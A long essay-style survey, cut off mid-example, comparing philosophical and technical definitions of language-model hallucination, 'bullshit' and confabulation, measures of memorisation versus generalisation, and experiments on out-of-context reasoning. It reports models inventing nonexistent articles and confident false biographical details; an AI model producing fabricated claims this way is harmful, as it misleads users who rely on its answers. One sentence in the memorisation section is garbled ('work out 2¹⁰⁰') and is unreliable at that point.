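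The definition doesn't fully include the older ones, though. Suppose a biography leaves out Varnham's birthday and a model's summary adds October 2. That is an extrinsic hallucination by the standard used for summaries, but under the new definition the claim is unknown, and unknown claims don't count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues also treat a claim about the population of Freedonia, a fictional country, as unknown. A researcher could declare the biography complete, as Liu and colleagues do with the article about the company, and mark everything missing from it as false, but then even Varnham's true birthday would count as false.

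The formula also doesn't quite match how Liu and colleagues describe it. They call hallucination "inaccurate (internal) world modeling", and they distinguish it from cases where a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. The formula covers only claims in the output, so March 14 is a hallucination because it is false. It may not be one under the description, because a model that spreads its probability over the whole year has no false belief about Varnham's birthday. Liu and colleagues also accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could hallucinate by being overconfident, which fits the formula better than the description. Their definition works best as a rule for labelling outputs that leaves the cause open.

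Hallucination in this sense is a relational property, because an output is judged against a standard that people choose. They choose W and P to suit a purpose, and Liu and colleagues concede that the conflict policy can be subjective. Once these are chosen, nobody's attitude affects whether an output counts as a hallucination. In the paper's chess example, a program can work out from the board that White can't capture Black's queen in one move because a pawn is in the way.

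### Is everything a model writes bullshit?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) instead define the problem by how the output is produced, so they don't need to compare each output with anything. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt contrasts the liar, who tries to lead people away from the truth, with the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true. A student who hasn't done the reading may write true sentences in an exam that are still bullshit.

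Frankfurt's bullshitter also hides what he is up to, which seems to require intentions. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which isn't. They are certain that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit and think it may also produce hard bullshit. They argue that it is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has some, its design suggests that they are to produce convincing, humanlike text.

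A rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, and Hicks and colleagues agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT produces text and appears to make assertions. But an automatic announcement at a railway station also appears to make an assertion, and the announcement system has no intentions. If track sensors trigger the words "The train is arriving", the announcement isn't bullshit in any useful sense, because it depends on where the train is. A lack of intentions therefore doesn't show that a model's output has no connection with the facts.

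Hicks and colleagues object to the term "hallucination" partly because it suggests that something unusual happens when the output is false. They think the same process produces true and false outputs. This claim is the first premise of the one-process argument. It holds for the sampling loop but not necessarily for the circuits.

They also worried that the word would encourage people to fix the model's inputs, an approach they thought had achieved little. Later evidence counts against that judgement. Liu and colleagues report that retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents, greatly reduces hallucinations on factual questions, though it helps less when the model has to infer the answer.

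### Accounts that pick out some outputs

In a 2025 reply that Wyatt summarises, Gunkel and Coghlan agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit. But they argue that a useful account must be selective, so they define bullshit by flaws in the output, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic and shallowness. Wyatt gives two examples. ChatGPT, asked for five recent articles on a theory of truth, lists five that don't exist. Claude, asked to review a draft paper like a strict referee, finds real flaws that its author had missed. Both responses are bullshit on Hicks and colleagues' account.

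Gunkel and Coghlan give two other reasons. First, models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Second, comparing a model to a human bullshitter makes the model seem too much like a person, because a human bullshitter can care about the truth and it is very doubtful that a model can. Wyatt finds these reasons strong but not decisive, because a more sophisticated account based on process might also be selective.

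Hicks and colleagues could answer that users can't tell the difference in advance. The list of invented articles looked fine until someone searched for them, so a warning about all output may be more useful than a label people can apply only after checking. This is a good reason to check what models write, but it isn't evidence that the list and the referee's report came about in the same way.

An account based on output still has to explain what makes a true statement bullshit. Wyatt borrows an example from Florian Cova, in which a waiter describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and then brings sardines in oil. The name corresponds to the ingredients, and an experienced diner might guess them, but it makes the dish sound far better than it is. Wyatt defines an assertion as bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but furthers none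 of the inquiry's aims.

This definition makes the label depend on what people want to know. If the model correctly guesses October 2, its answer helps someone who only wants to send flowers to Varnham on the right day, but does very little for a biographer who needs evidence for the date. The same guess could therefore be bullshit for the biographer but not for the person sending flowers.

In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) use statistical text analysis to study whether chatbots play what they call the "language game of bullshit". A measure like this might detect inflated or empty prose, but it couldn't distinguish a correct guess from an incorrect one, because "She was born on October 2" and "She was born on March 14" have the same style.

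Wyatt also defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. This definition is hard to apply to a language model without deciding how to divide up its processes. If the process is next-token prediction in general, a model that is usually helpful isn't bullshitting even when it invents a birthday. If the process is answering questions about obscure birthdays, and the model is right about one time in 500, it is bullshitting nearly every time someone asks. So even this account, which starts from outputs, raises the question of whether a model has one process or several.

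### Models that check their answers

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, also judges output by how it was produced, but doesn't count everything a model writes as bullshit. Fisher objects that Hicks and colleagues' account requires models to say things, which normally requires intentions. Wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, for example, isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without referring to mental states, as giving propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether it is true or false.

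On this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT set it in the summer of 1992 and described Major emerging soaked and smiling. In November the same prompt produced the answer that there was no record of the incident. Fisher first thought that ChatGPT might have begun checking its answers, but notes that other users could still get false stories from similar prompts. The example shows what a checking system would achieve, but doesn't prove that ChatGPT had one.

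A system could check its output by comparing a finished answer with online sources before showing it to the user, sending a calculation to a separate program, or retrieving a statement instead of generating one. The sources need not be good. People who sincerely repeat what they read in a bad newspaper aren't bullshitting, and Fisher treats models the same way.

Fisher's definition therefore classifies some answers very differently than checking them against the world would. Under this definition, a model that correctly answers "Canberra" without any check is bullshitting, but a model that looks up Varnham's birthday on an unreliable website and gives the wrong date isn't. Requested fiction is exempt because the prompt doesn't ask for facts.

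What counts as assessing an answer is less clear. Fisher's examples are mostly separate steps, such as a search, but a model might answer or abstain based on whether a name is familiar, without a separate step. Fisher asks whether the output is constrained by available information that would confirm or refute its content. Familiarity with a name is evidence about whether the model is likely to be right, but it doesn't confirm or refute any particular date, so this case is borderline.

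### Confabulation and other words

Some writers prefer "confabulation", a term from psychology. Edwards, writing in Ars Technica in 2023, explained that people confabulate when the brain convincingly fills a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. Edwards thought the word imperfect but better than "hallucination", because ChatGPT also fills gaps with plausible words. Hicks and colleagues object that "confabulation", like "hallucination", suggests something exceptional, as if the model filled gaps only when it was wrong.

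Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the two things compared are too different, because there is no workable way to match their parts, or because the thing used for comparison is itself unclear, and that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. Hallucinations are conscious perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucination also belongs to perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action.

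Pantsar and Fabry consider "confabulation" little better. Researchers define it in several ways. The narrower definition that Edwards seems to have in mind involves seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and chatbots have no personal past. "Soft bullshit" is supposed to require no intentions, but Pantsar and Fabry point out that its definition still refers to the speaker's agenda, which a chatbot doesn't have.

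Pantsar and Fabry prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect". These describe March 14 well, but they don't cover a lucky guess, which is accurate, or a true detail that a summary adds without support. "Guess" and "unsupported" are just as plain and would cover those cases. A familiar word could also be worth keeping once someone has defined it, since people talk about computer memory without supposing that computers remember as people do. Pantsar and Fabry reply that people are more likely to take such words literally when the machine holds a conversation. They may be right, but that is a reason to choose words carefully and has no bearing on how many mechanisms a model contains.

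Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, keeps the term "hallucination" because it is customary. Mácha explains hallucination by arguing that language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no internal representation of propositions, the claims that statements make and that can be true or false, so truth can't constrain what the models write. Mácha calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that training data and prompts contain falsehoods and nothing reliably marks which statements are true. Even a model trained only on true sentences could combine them into a false one.

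Under this distinction, the claim about Pluto comes from the truth source problem, since an old corpus contains it. Mácha calls an invented birthday a confabulation, a confident claim that doesn't occur in the training data, and attributes it to the missing propositions. Mácha also thinks models differ from Frankfurt's bullshitters, who understand what truth is and could speak truthfully if they wished.

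Like explanations based on architecture, the lack of propositions can't explain why some answers are false and others true, because the model also lacks them when it correctly answers "Canberra". Mácha recognises that the most probable continuation is often true, but then something else must explain why "Canberra" is true and "March 14" is false.

Whether language models lack propositions is also an empirical question. The Texas and California experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that a network can represent which state a question is about and use it to find the capital, but doesn't show that the network represents "Austin is the capital of Texas" as something true or false. Mácha argues that the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal to locate propositions in a network's middle layers plays down how common hallucinations are. But false answers alone don't show that a network lacks propositions,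 because people represent propositions and are often wrong.

### Which positions need the one-process view?

Hicks and colleagues' conclusion can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that models don't care about truth, which could hold however many mechanisms a network has, because caring is a mental attitude. The strong reading is that nothing in the production of an answer responds to truth, which requires the strong forms of the first two premises of the one-process argument. The weak reading is easier to defend, but it can't support their claim that "hallucination" misdescribes the process, because a network without attitudes could still produce true and false answers differently.

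Mácha's explanation requires something close to the one-process view, because it assumes that networks produce every output without representing propositions. Evidence that networks represent propositions for some questions but not others would undermine the explanation.

Fisher's position is compatible with one process in the bare model, because the assistant built around that model can include a check. The reference-world definition, Gunkel and Coghlan's account and the case against mental metaphors don't depend on the one-process view. They would hold whether researchers found a special circuit for made-up birthdays or found that the same circuit produced every answer.

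Defining hallucination by the model's state is compatible with one process too, because a single mechanism can produce near certainty about Canberra and great uncertainty about Varnham. "Confabulation" is a riskier term if it means filling a gap in memory, because it implies that the network does something different when it has no stored answer.

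## What makes an output memorised or generalised

A model that completes "Shall I compare thee to a summer's" with "day" has almost certainly memorised the line, while one that correctly adds 482317 and 269458 has almost certainly not memorised the answer. Many outputs are harder to classify, because a model can reproduce text from its training data that it could have predicted without having seen it. Researchers have therefore developed several measures of memorisation. All are meant to detect dependence on particular training examples, but they work in different ways and sometimes give opposite results.

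### Reproducing the training text

The most common test is whether a model continues a training passage word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if it meets two conditions:

- The training data contain s immediately after some string p that is k tokens long.
- The model produces s when given p as a prompt and made to take the most probable token at each step.

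Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Researchers need the training passage to run this test, but they don't have to train any models, so they can use it on large ones.

Whether a model reproduces a passage from its training data depends heavily on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues gave a 6-billion-parameter model part of each passage and tested whether it produced the next 50 tokens. It did so for 33% of passages when the prompt was 50 tokens long and 65% when it was 450 tokens long. The sample had unusually many repeated passages, so these percentages don't apply to the whole corpus, but they show that a model may have memorised a passage that it fails to reproduce from a short prompt.

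The test can also err the other way, by counting text as memorised when any good model could predict it. To check for this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a similarly sized model trained on them. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

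Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, make a comparison of this kind part of the definition. They measure the probability that a model gives to a training passage, and then do the same for N similar passages that it can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training ended. For a training passage s they compute:

p̂(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

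They claim memorisation only if this value is very small. For example, if none of 5,000 unseen passages scores as high as s, the value is 1/5001, or about 0.0002.

Comparison with unseen passages makes a large difference for short passages. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of training passages, but the false-positive rate, estimated from unseen passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single supposedly unseen passage that turned out to be in the training data.

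A model can also have memorised text that it would almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gives to *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, with those it gives to a later novel by the same author. The threshold for memorisation was a probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage, which a model reaches by giving each token a probability of about 0.38. Producing such a passage by sampling would still take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) states that text must be memorised before it can be extracted, but that whether it is memorised doesn't depend on whether it can be extracted.

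### Training again without the text

A more direct way to test whether an output depends on a training example is to remove the example and train again. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation this way for classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to inputs such as photographs. For a training method A, a dataset S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

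mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without i]

Here h is the trained network. If networks trained with a certain photograph of a penguin label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.85. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5.

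In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated that removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained a few thousand networks on random subsets of the data and, for each image, compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this method to text. Their score for a document x is:

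mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), with x in S] − E[M(A(S), x), with x not in S]

M is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens, and E is the average over random subsets S. For each of three datasets, 400 small models were each trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300.

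A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. A routine report on new stock options scored only 0.036, because the dataset contained many others that differed in little more than the company's name and the prices. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to find information that came from a single document and exclude common knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France".

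Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and found 50-token sequences that it could complete from the first half. They then deleted all exact copies of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the surviving sequences had near-duplicates in the data, and others, such as counting, were easy to predict.

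Liu and colleagues conclude that exact overlap is a poor test of whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues accept that near-duplicates matter, but they count a text as part of the training data if a near-duplicate is there, so completing the text can still be evidence of memorisation. The experiment is compatible with both positions. It shows that we have to decide which texts count as the same before we can say whether an output depends on one of them.

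### Counting bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can output a string without having memorised it. For example, a model asked to repeat "cat" 1,000 times will produce a long string of cats. They propose measuring how many bits of information a trained model θ̂ holds about a text x beyond what a reference model θ already provides. The reference model stands for the general patterns in the data. They call the difference unintended memorisation:

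mem_U(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

H(x | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of x for someone who has the reference model, and H(x | θ, θ̂) is the length for someone who has both models. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the researchers estimate them from the probabilities that the models give to x:

mem_U(x) ≈ log₂ max{p(x | θ̂), p(x | θ)} − log₂ p(x | θ)

Suppose, unlike in the earlier examples, that one parish newsletter in the training data gives Odile Varnham's birthday as October 2. If the reference model gives that date a probability of 1 in 365, describing it takes 8.5 bits. If the trained model gives it a probability of 1 in 2, that falls to 1 bit, so the trained model has memorised 7.5 bits. But a good reference model might already be able to work out 2¹⁰⁰. The trained model would then save almost no bits, and Morris and colleagues would attribute its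 correct answer to generalisation.

They also used this measure to estimate how much a model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so anything the models learned about them was memorised. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. As the researchers added strings, the total a model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the best weights. A storage limit also affects which facts and rules a model can learn together.

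When the team trained models on a large set of ordinary text without duplicates, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so the team attributed all successful extraction to generalisation. This doesn't conflict with the results for *The Da Vinci Code*. The team's models were small and trained on text without duplicates, whereas large models are often trained on corpora that contain many copies and quotations of popular books.

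What counts as memorised also depends on the choice of reference model. For ordinary text, the team used a model trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training data. If the reference model has memorised a sonnet, the smaller model's knowledge of the sonnet will count as generalisation.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Word-for-word reproduction may also have several causes. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied passages that a family of open models, Pythia, continued exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They divided the passages into three categories:

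- **Recitation** covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses. This is narrower than the usual sense of the word, which includes any word-for-word reproduction.
- **Reconstruction** covers passages that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, which a model could continue even if it had never seen them.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, including rare passages that a model reproduces after few exposures.

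Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorised passages in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.3% in the largest (12 billion). Reconstruction barely increased, which suggests that even the smallest model had learned to continue simple patterns.

Prashanth and colleagues also tested whether the categories reflect real differences. They built statistical models to predict which passages Pythia would memorise from properties such as the number of duplicates and the rarity of the tokens. Separate predictors for the three categories were more accurate overall than a single predictor for all passages, although the one for recollection wrongly labelled many passages as memorised. Additional duplicates made a passage with few copies more likely to be memorised but hardly affected one that already had many.

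This is good evidence that different properties of a text matter in different categories, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, because the researchers sorted the passages by their text and frequency in the corpus. A single storage mechanism could produce the same difference between rare and common passages if the effect of repetition were strong at first and then levelled off.

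### Testing the measures on three passages

Three invented examples show how far the measures disagree. Suppose a model correctly continues each of these passages: a list in a single document that runs from "Item 4310" to "Item 4360", a paragraph from a software licence that appears 1,000 times in the training data, and the newsletter's sentence giving Varnham's birthday, which appears once.

| Measure | Counting list | Licence | Birthday |
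|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a prefix | Extractable | Extractable | Extractable |
| Comparison with unseen passages | Not shown to be memorised | Memorised | Memorised, if the model rarely predicts unseen birthdays |
| Removal of one document | Near zero | Near zero | High |
| Bits beyond a reference model | Near zero | Near zero if the reference model also learned the licence | High if the reference model didn't learn the date |
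| Three categories | Reconstruction | Recitation | Recollection |

Most people would probably consider the licence the clearest case of memorisation, yet it scores near zero when researchers remove one document, because 999 copies remain. Training on a random quarter of the data would still include about 250 copies. Removing all 1,000 copies would give a high score. The low score therefore means that the output doesn't depend on any one copy, but it doesn't show whether the model has stored the paragraph.

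Extraction has the opposite weakness, since it classifies the list of items as memorised even if the model was only counting. It can also miss the birthday, because a model might answer "October 2" when asked when Varnham was born but fail to continue the newsletter in its original words. A test for exact wording wouldn't detect this factual recall.

### Three meanings of generalisation

"Generalisation" is just as ambiguous. In statistics, a model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on its training data, where both come from the same source. The usual measure is the generalisation gap:

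gap = L(test data) − L(training data)

L is the average loss. A small gap alone doesn't make a model good, because a model that gives every token the same probability has no gap and is useless.

Feldman proved that, on average over datasets, the mean memorisation score equals the gap in accuracy between training and test data. More memorisation therefore means a larger gap, but it need not mean worse performance on new data. Suppose one classifier correctly labels 80% of its training images and 78% of new ones, while another correctly labels 100% and 85%. The second memorises more, with a gap of 15 percentage points rather than 2, but it also labels new images more accurately.

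People often use "generalisation" to mean success on cases unlike the training data. A model can have the lowest possible test loss and still fail on such cases. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small transformer trained on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: they contain equal numbers of each letter, and no "a" comes after a "b". The researchers then gave the model prompts that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa". The model could still follow the first rule by adding "bb".

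On average, the model did this for 43.7% of such prompts. The researchers also trained two other models with extra examples meant to help one and mislead the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the unusual prompts varied widely. The test data contained no strings of this kind, so the loss didn't depend on how the models completed them.

A stricter meaning of generalisation is that the model uses a rule. Success on new cases doesn't always show this either. Suppose a network stores the sums of all 4,095 pairs of two-digit numbers in which the first number is no larger than the second. It can answer the other 4,005 pairs, all absent from its training data, by swapping the numbers and looking up the result, without adding. Conversely, a network might use a rule and still fail on some new cases. If it adds column by column but has room for only six columns,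 it will do well on new six-digit sums but fail on seven-digit ones.

### Why memorisation and generalisation are not opposites

The rules of English don't imply that Paris is the capital of France, so a model has to learn it as a fact. It may then be able to use the fact in a sentence that no one has written before. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) would call this "comprehension", because it limits memorisation to nearly exact sequences of tokens. The paper also says that the accuracy of a final answer doesn't show which process produced it. Under a broader definition of memorisation, the fact is memorised and its use in new wording is generalisation, so both words describe the same answer.

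A single training process can produce both abilities. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied a simple mathematical case. Each training example is a list of random numbers x with a label of +1 or −1. A share 1 − ε of the labels follow a fixed rule, and the remaining share ε are random "facts":

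y = sign(w* · x / √d) with probability 1 − ε, and y = ±1 at random with probability ε

Here w* is the hidden list of numbers that defines the rule, and d is its length. The network has to learn the rule for use on new examples and also return the random labels when it sees the old examples again. Farné and colleagues measure failures at these two tasks as separate errors. The network isn't told which labels are facts, and nothing in its training data distinguishes them from noise. Calculating the memorisation error therefore requires a record of how each label arose. A single training objective covers both tasks, which supports the one-process view of the objective, though the trained network could still handle the tasks differently.

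Memorising rare examples can even make a model better at handling new ones. Feldman's long-tail argument explains why:

1. Many datasets have a few common kinds of example and a "long tail" of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species seen from many angles.
2. A network often can't label a rare kind correctly until it has seen at least one example.
3. In a dataset of n examples, some kinds appear exactly once. To label these kinds correctly in future, the network has to learn the label from a single example, which is memorisation by Feldman's definition.
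4. Some of these kinds make up about 1/n of all cases, so they are fairly likely to come up again. Others are so rare that they almost certainly won't. The network can't tell them apart from one example each.
5. A network that refuses to memorise single examples will therefore miss useful ones, so the best strategy is to memorise them all, including those that turn out to be useless.

Feldman calculated how much error a model adds by failing to fit one-off examples from a typical long-tailed distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. In a task with ten labels, failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to an error rate that could otherwise be as low as 15%.

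Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set reduced it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but they also found 1,298 test images for which exactly one training image made a large difference to accuracy. In most of these cases the two images looked alike, as the argument predicts.

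The argument doesn't carry over fully to language models. It concerns labels in classification, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) finds it unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. A photograph of one penguin also helps a network recognise other penguins, but Varnham's birthday reveals nothing about another organist's, so memorising it helps only with other questions about Varnham. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also combine rare things it has memorised to handle new cases.

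*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how neural networks can memorise exceptions while following the general pattern elsewhere, so that the damage to their predictions stays local. For example, a network that stores the penguin as a bird that can't fly doesn't have to change what it has learned about other birds. The older view that memorisation prevents generalisation came from cases where it does, such as a curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph, including the errors, and often predicts new points badly as a result.

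### Training history, behaviour and mechanism

Of the definitions in this section, those of Feldman and of Zhang and colleagues depend most purely on training history. Their scores are averages over many training runs, so they describe a training method and a dataset rather than any one network. Extraction combines behaviour with history, because researchers check what the model produces and then whether that text was in its training data. The generalisation gap and success on unusual cases also concern behaviour, judged against the training data. The measure proposed by Morris and colleagues compares the probabilities that two finished models assign to a text. It shows how much information a model holds about the text, but not how the model stores or uses that information.

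Only the use of a rule is directly about mechanism. Researchers have to examine the network itself to establish whether a model used a rule, because none of these measures can show it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) did this and found that circuits for generalisation appeared to be parts of the circuits for memorisation.

Memorised outputs and learned rules both depend on training data, so this dependence alone doesn't separate memorisation from generalisation. A model trained without any arithmetic would presumably be unable to add, although removing any single sum from the training data would make almost no difference.

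Zhang and colleagues measured this spread by calculating how much each training document affected predictions on other texts. For most new texts, no single document had much effect. Predictions on a few texts depended strongly on one document, usually because it was nearly identical to the text being predicted. On this measure, memorisation and generalisation are two ends of a scale, from outputs that depend on one example to those that depend on thousands. A network could use one mechanism across the whole scale, or different mechanisms at each end.

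## How one learned association yields both true inferences and false claims

Suppose a model learns in training that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. If it then answers that Raul speaks French, it has generalised, because Raul's language wasn't in the training text. Now suppose the model also learns that Alice codes in Java. If it answers that Raul codes in Java too, most people would call that a hallucination, since a person's city doesn't determine which programming language they use. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that both answers come from the same mechanism, and they make the strongest experimental case for that claim.

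They call this mechanism out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from facts a model learned in training that aren't in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. They took a trained model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small set of texts describing Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

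### A hundred invented people

Huang and colleagues invented 100 names and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared one fact, such as a home city, and one implication, such as a language. The training texts gave the fact for all 100 people but the implication for only four people in each group. They fine-tuned five open models on these texts, then tested the models on the implications for the other 80 people.

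One version of the experiment linked cities to their real languages. The other four used arbitrary links. One of these gave each city a wrong language, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The other three paired countries of birth with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with kinds of music.

For each question, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers (the five facts and the five implications) by the probability the model gave them. An expected answer in first place has rank 0. A model that ordered the candidates at random would average 4.5, and one that knew only that the answer must be a language would average 2. These are the mean ranks over three runs:

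| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

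The models usually learned the arbitrary links from four examples each. In 17 of the 20 arbitrary cases, the mean rank was better than 2, which is what a model would get by knowing only the type of answer. But some were only slightly better, and Qwen failed to learn two of the links. The researchers tried six learning rates (sizes of training step) and reported results from the one that gave the best test rank, so the table shows what the models can learn under favourable conditions.

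Every model learned the real link better than any arbitrary one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real link was easier to learn because it agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining. This also makes the two kinds of link harder to compare. A model that already associates Paris with French may not need the four examples, but it has to learn from them that Parisians code in Java. Similar answers could then come from an old association in the first case and a new one in the second.

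Calling the arbitrary answers hallucinations is also debatable. Raul doesn't exist, so no fact makes "Raul codes in Java" false, and every Parisian whose programming language appears in the training texts does use Java. The conclusion is poor mainly because we know that a person's city doesn't determine their programming language. The mean rank also doesn't measure the models' confidence.

A second experiment used the names of 500 real people from a set of trivia questions. The researchers assigned each person one of ten birthplaces and paired each birthplace at random with a sport. The training data included both the birthplace and the sport for half the people. The correct answer's mean rank ranged from 0.68 to 3.30 among 20 candidates, compared with 4.5 for ranking all the sports first but in random order. Llama's result varied too much between runs to be very informative.

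### Why two matrices infer what one can't

To study how a network makes such inferences, Huang and colleagues trained a very small transformer with one attention head and no feed-forward layers. They gave it a person and a relation, such as "Raul" and "speaks", and trained it to produce the answer. The training data contained 20 pairs of a fact and an implication, with four people for each pair. Only one of the four appeared with both the fact and the implication.

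An attention head normally uses two matrices (tables of weights). The value matrix turns each token into a vector, and the output matrix turns that vector into a contribution to the result. Theorists often multiply the two and train the product as a single matrix, because it can represent exactly the same functions. When Huang and colleagues trained both versions, both learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices gave the right implications for the other people.

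If the head gives equal attention to the person s and the relation r, the score of an answer a is the sum of two entries in the merged matrix W:

score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

In the merged version, W(French, Raul) is a separate weight. Raul appears in training only in the prompt "Raul lives in", where every language is a wrong answer, so training lowers Raul's weights for all 20 languages equally. The word "speaks" favours languages over cities, but it favours all languages equally because they are equally common. The model therefore gives all 20 languages the same score when asked what Raul speaks.

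With separate matrices, each person and each answer has a vector, and W(French, Raul) is the product of Raul's vector and the vector for French. It can't change independently of the other entries. The inference then works as follows:

1. Alice appears with both Paris and French, so training aligns her vector with both answers, which brings the vectors for Paris and French closer together.
2. Raul appears with Paris, so training aligns his vector with Paris and therefore also with French.
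3. The vector for "speaks" raises the scores of languages over those of cities, which leaves French as the top answer.

Separate matrices allow this arrangement but don't require it, since they could also represent a network in which all the languages tie for Raul. The languages don't tie because of how the network is trained. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, tends towards the setting with the smallest weights that separate right from wrong answers by a given margin.

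"Smallest" means something different for the two versions. For the merged matrix it means the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For separate matrices, the total size of the two is smallest when their product has the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the product's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along each of its main directions:

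‖W‖_F = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ²)  and  ‖W‖_* = Σ σᵢ

A small example, which leaves out the relations, shows the difference. Suppose training has fixed three entries at 1 and left Raul's entry for French open:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

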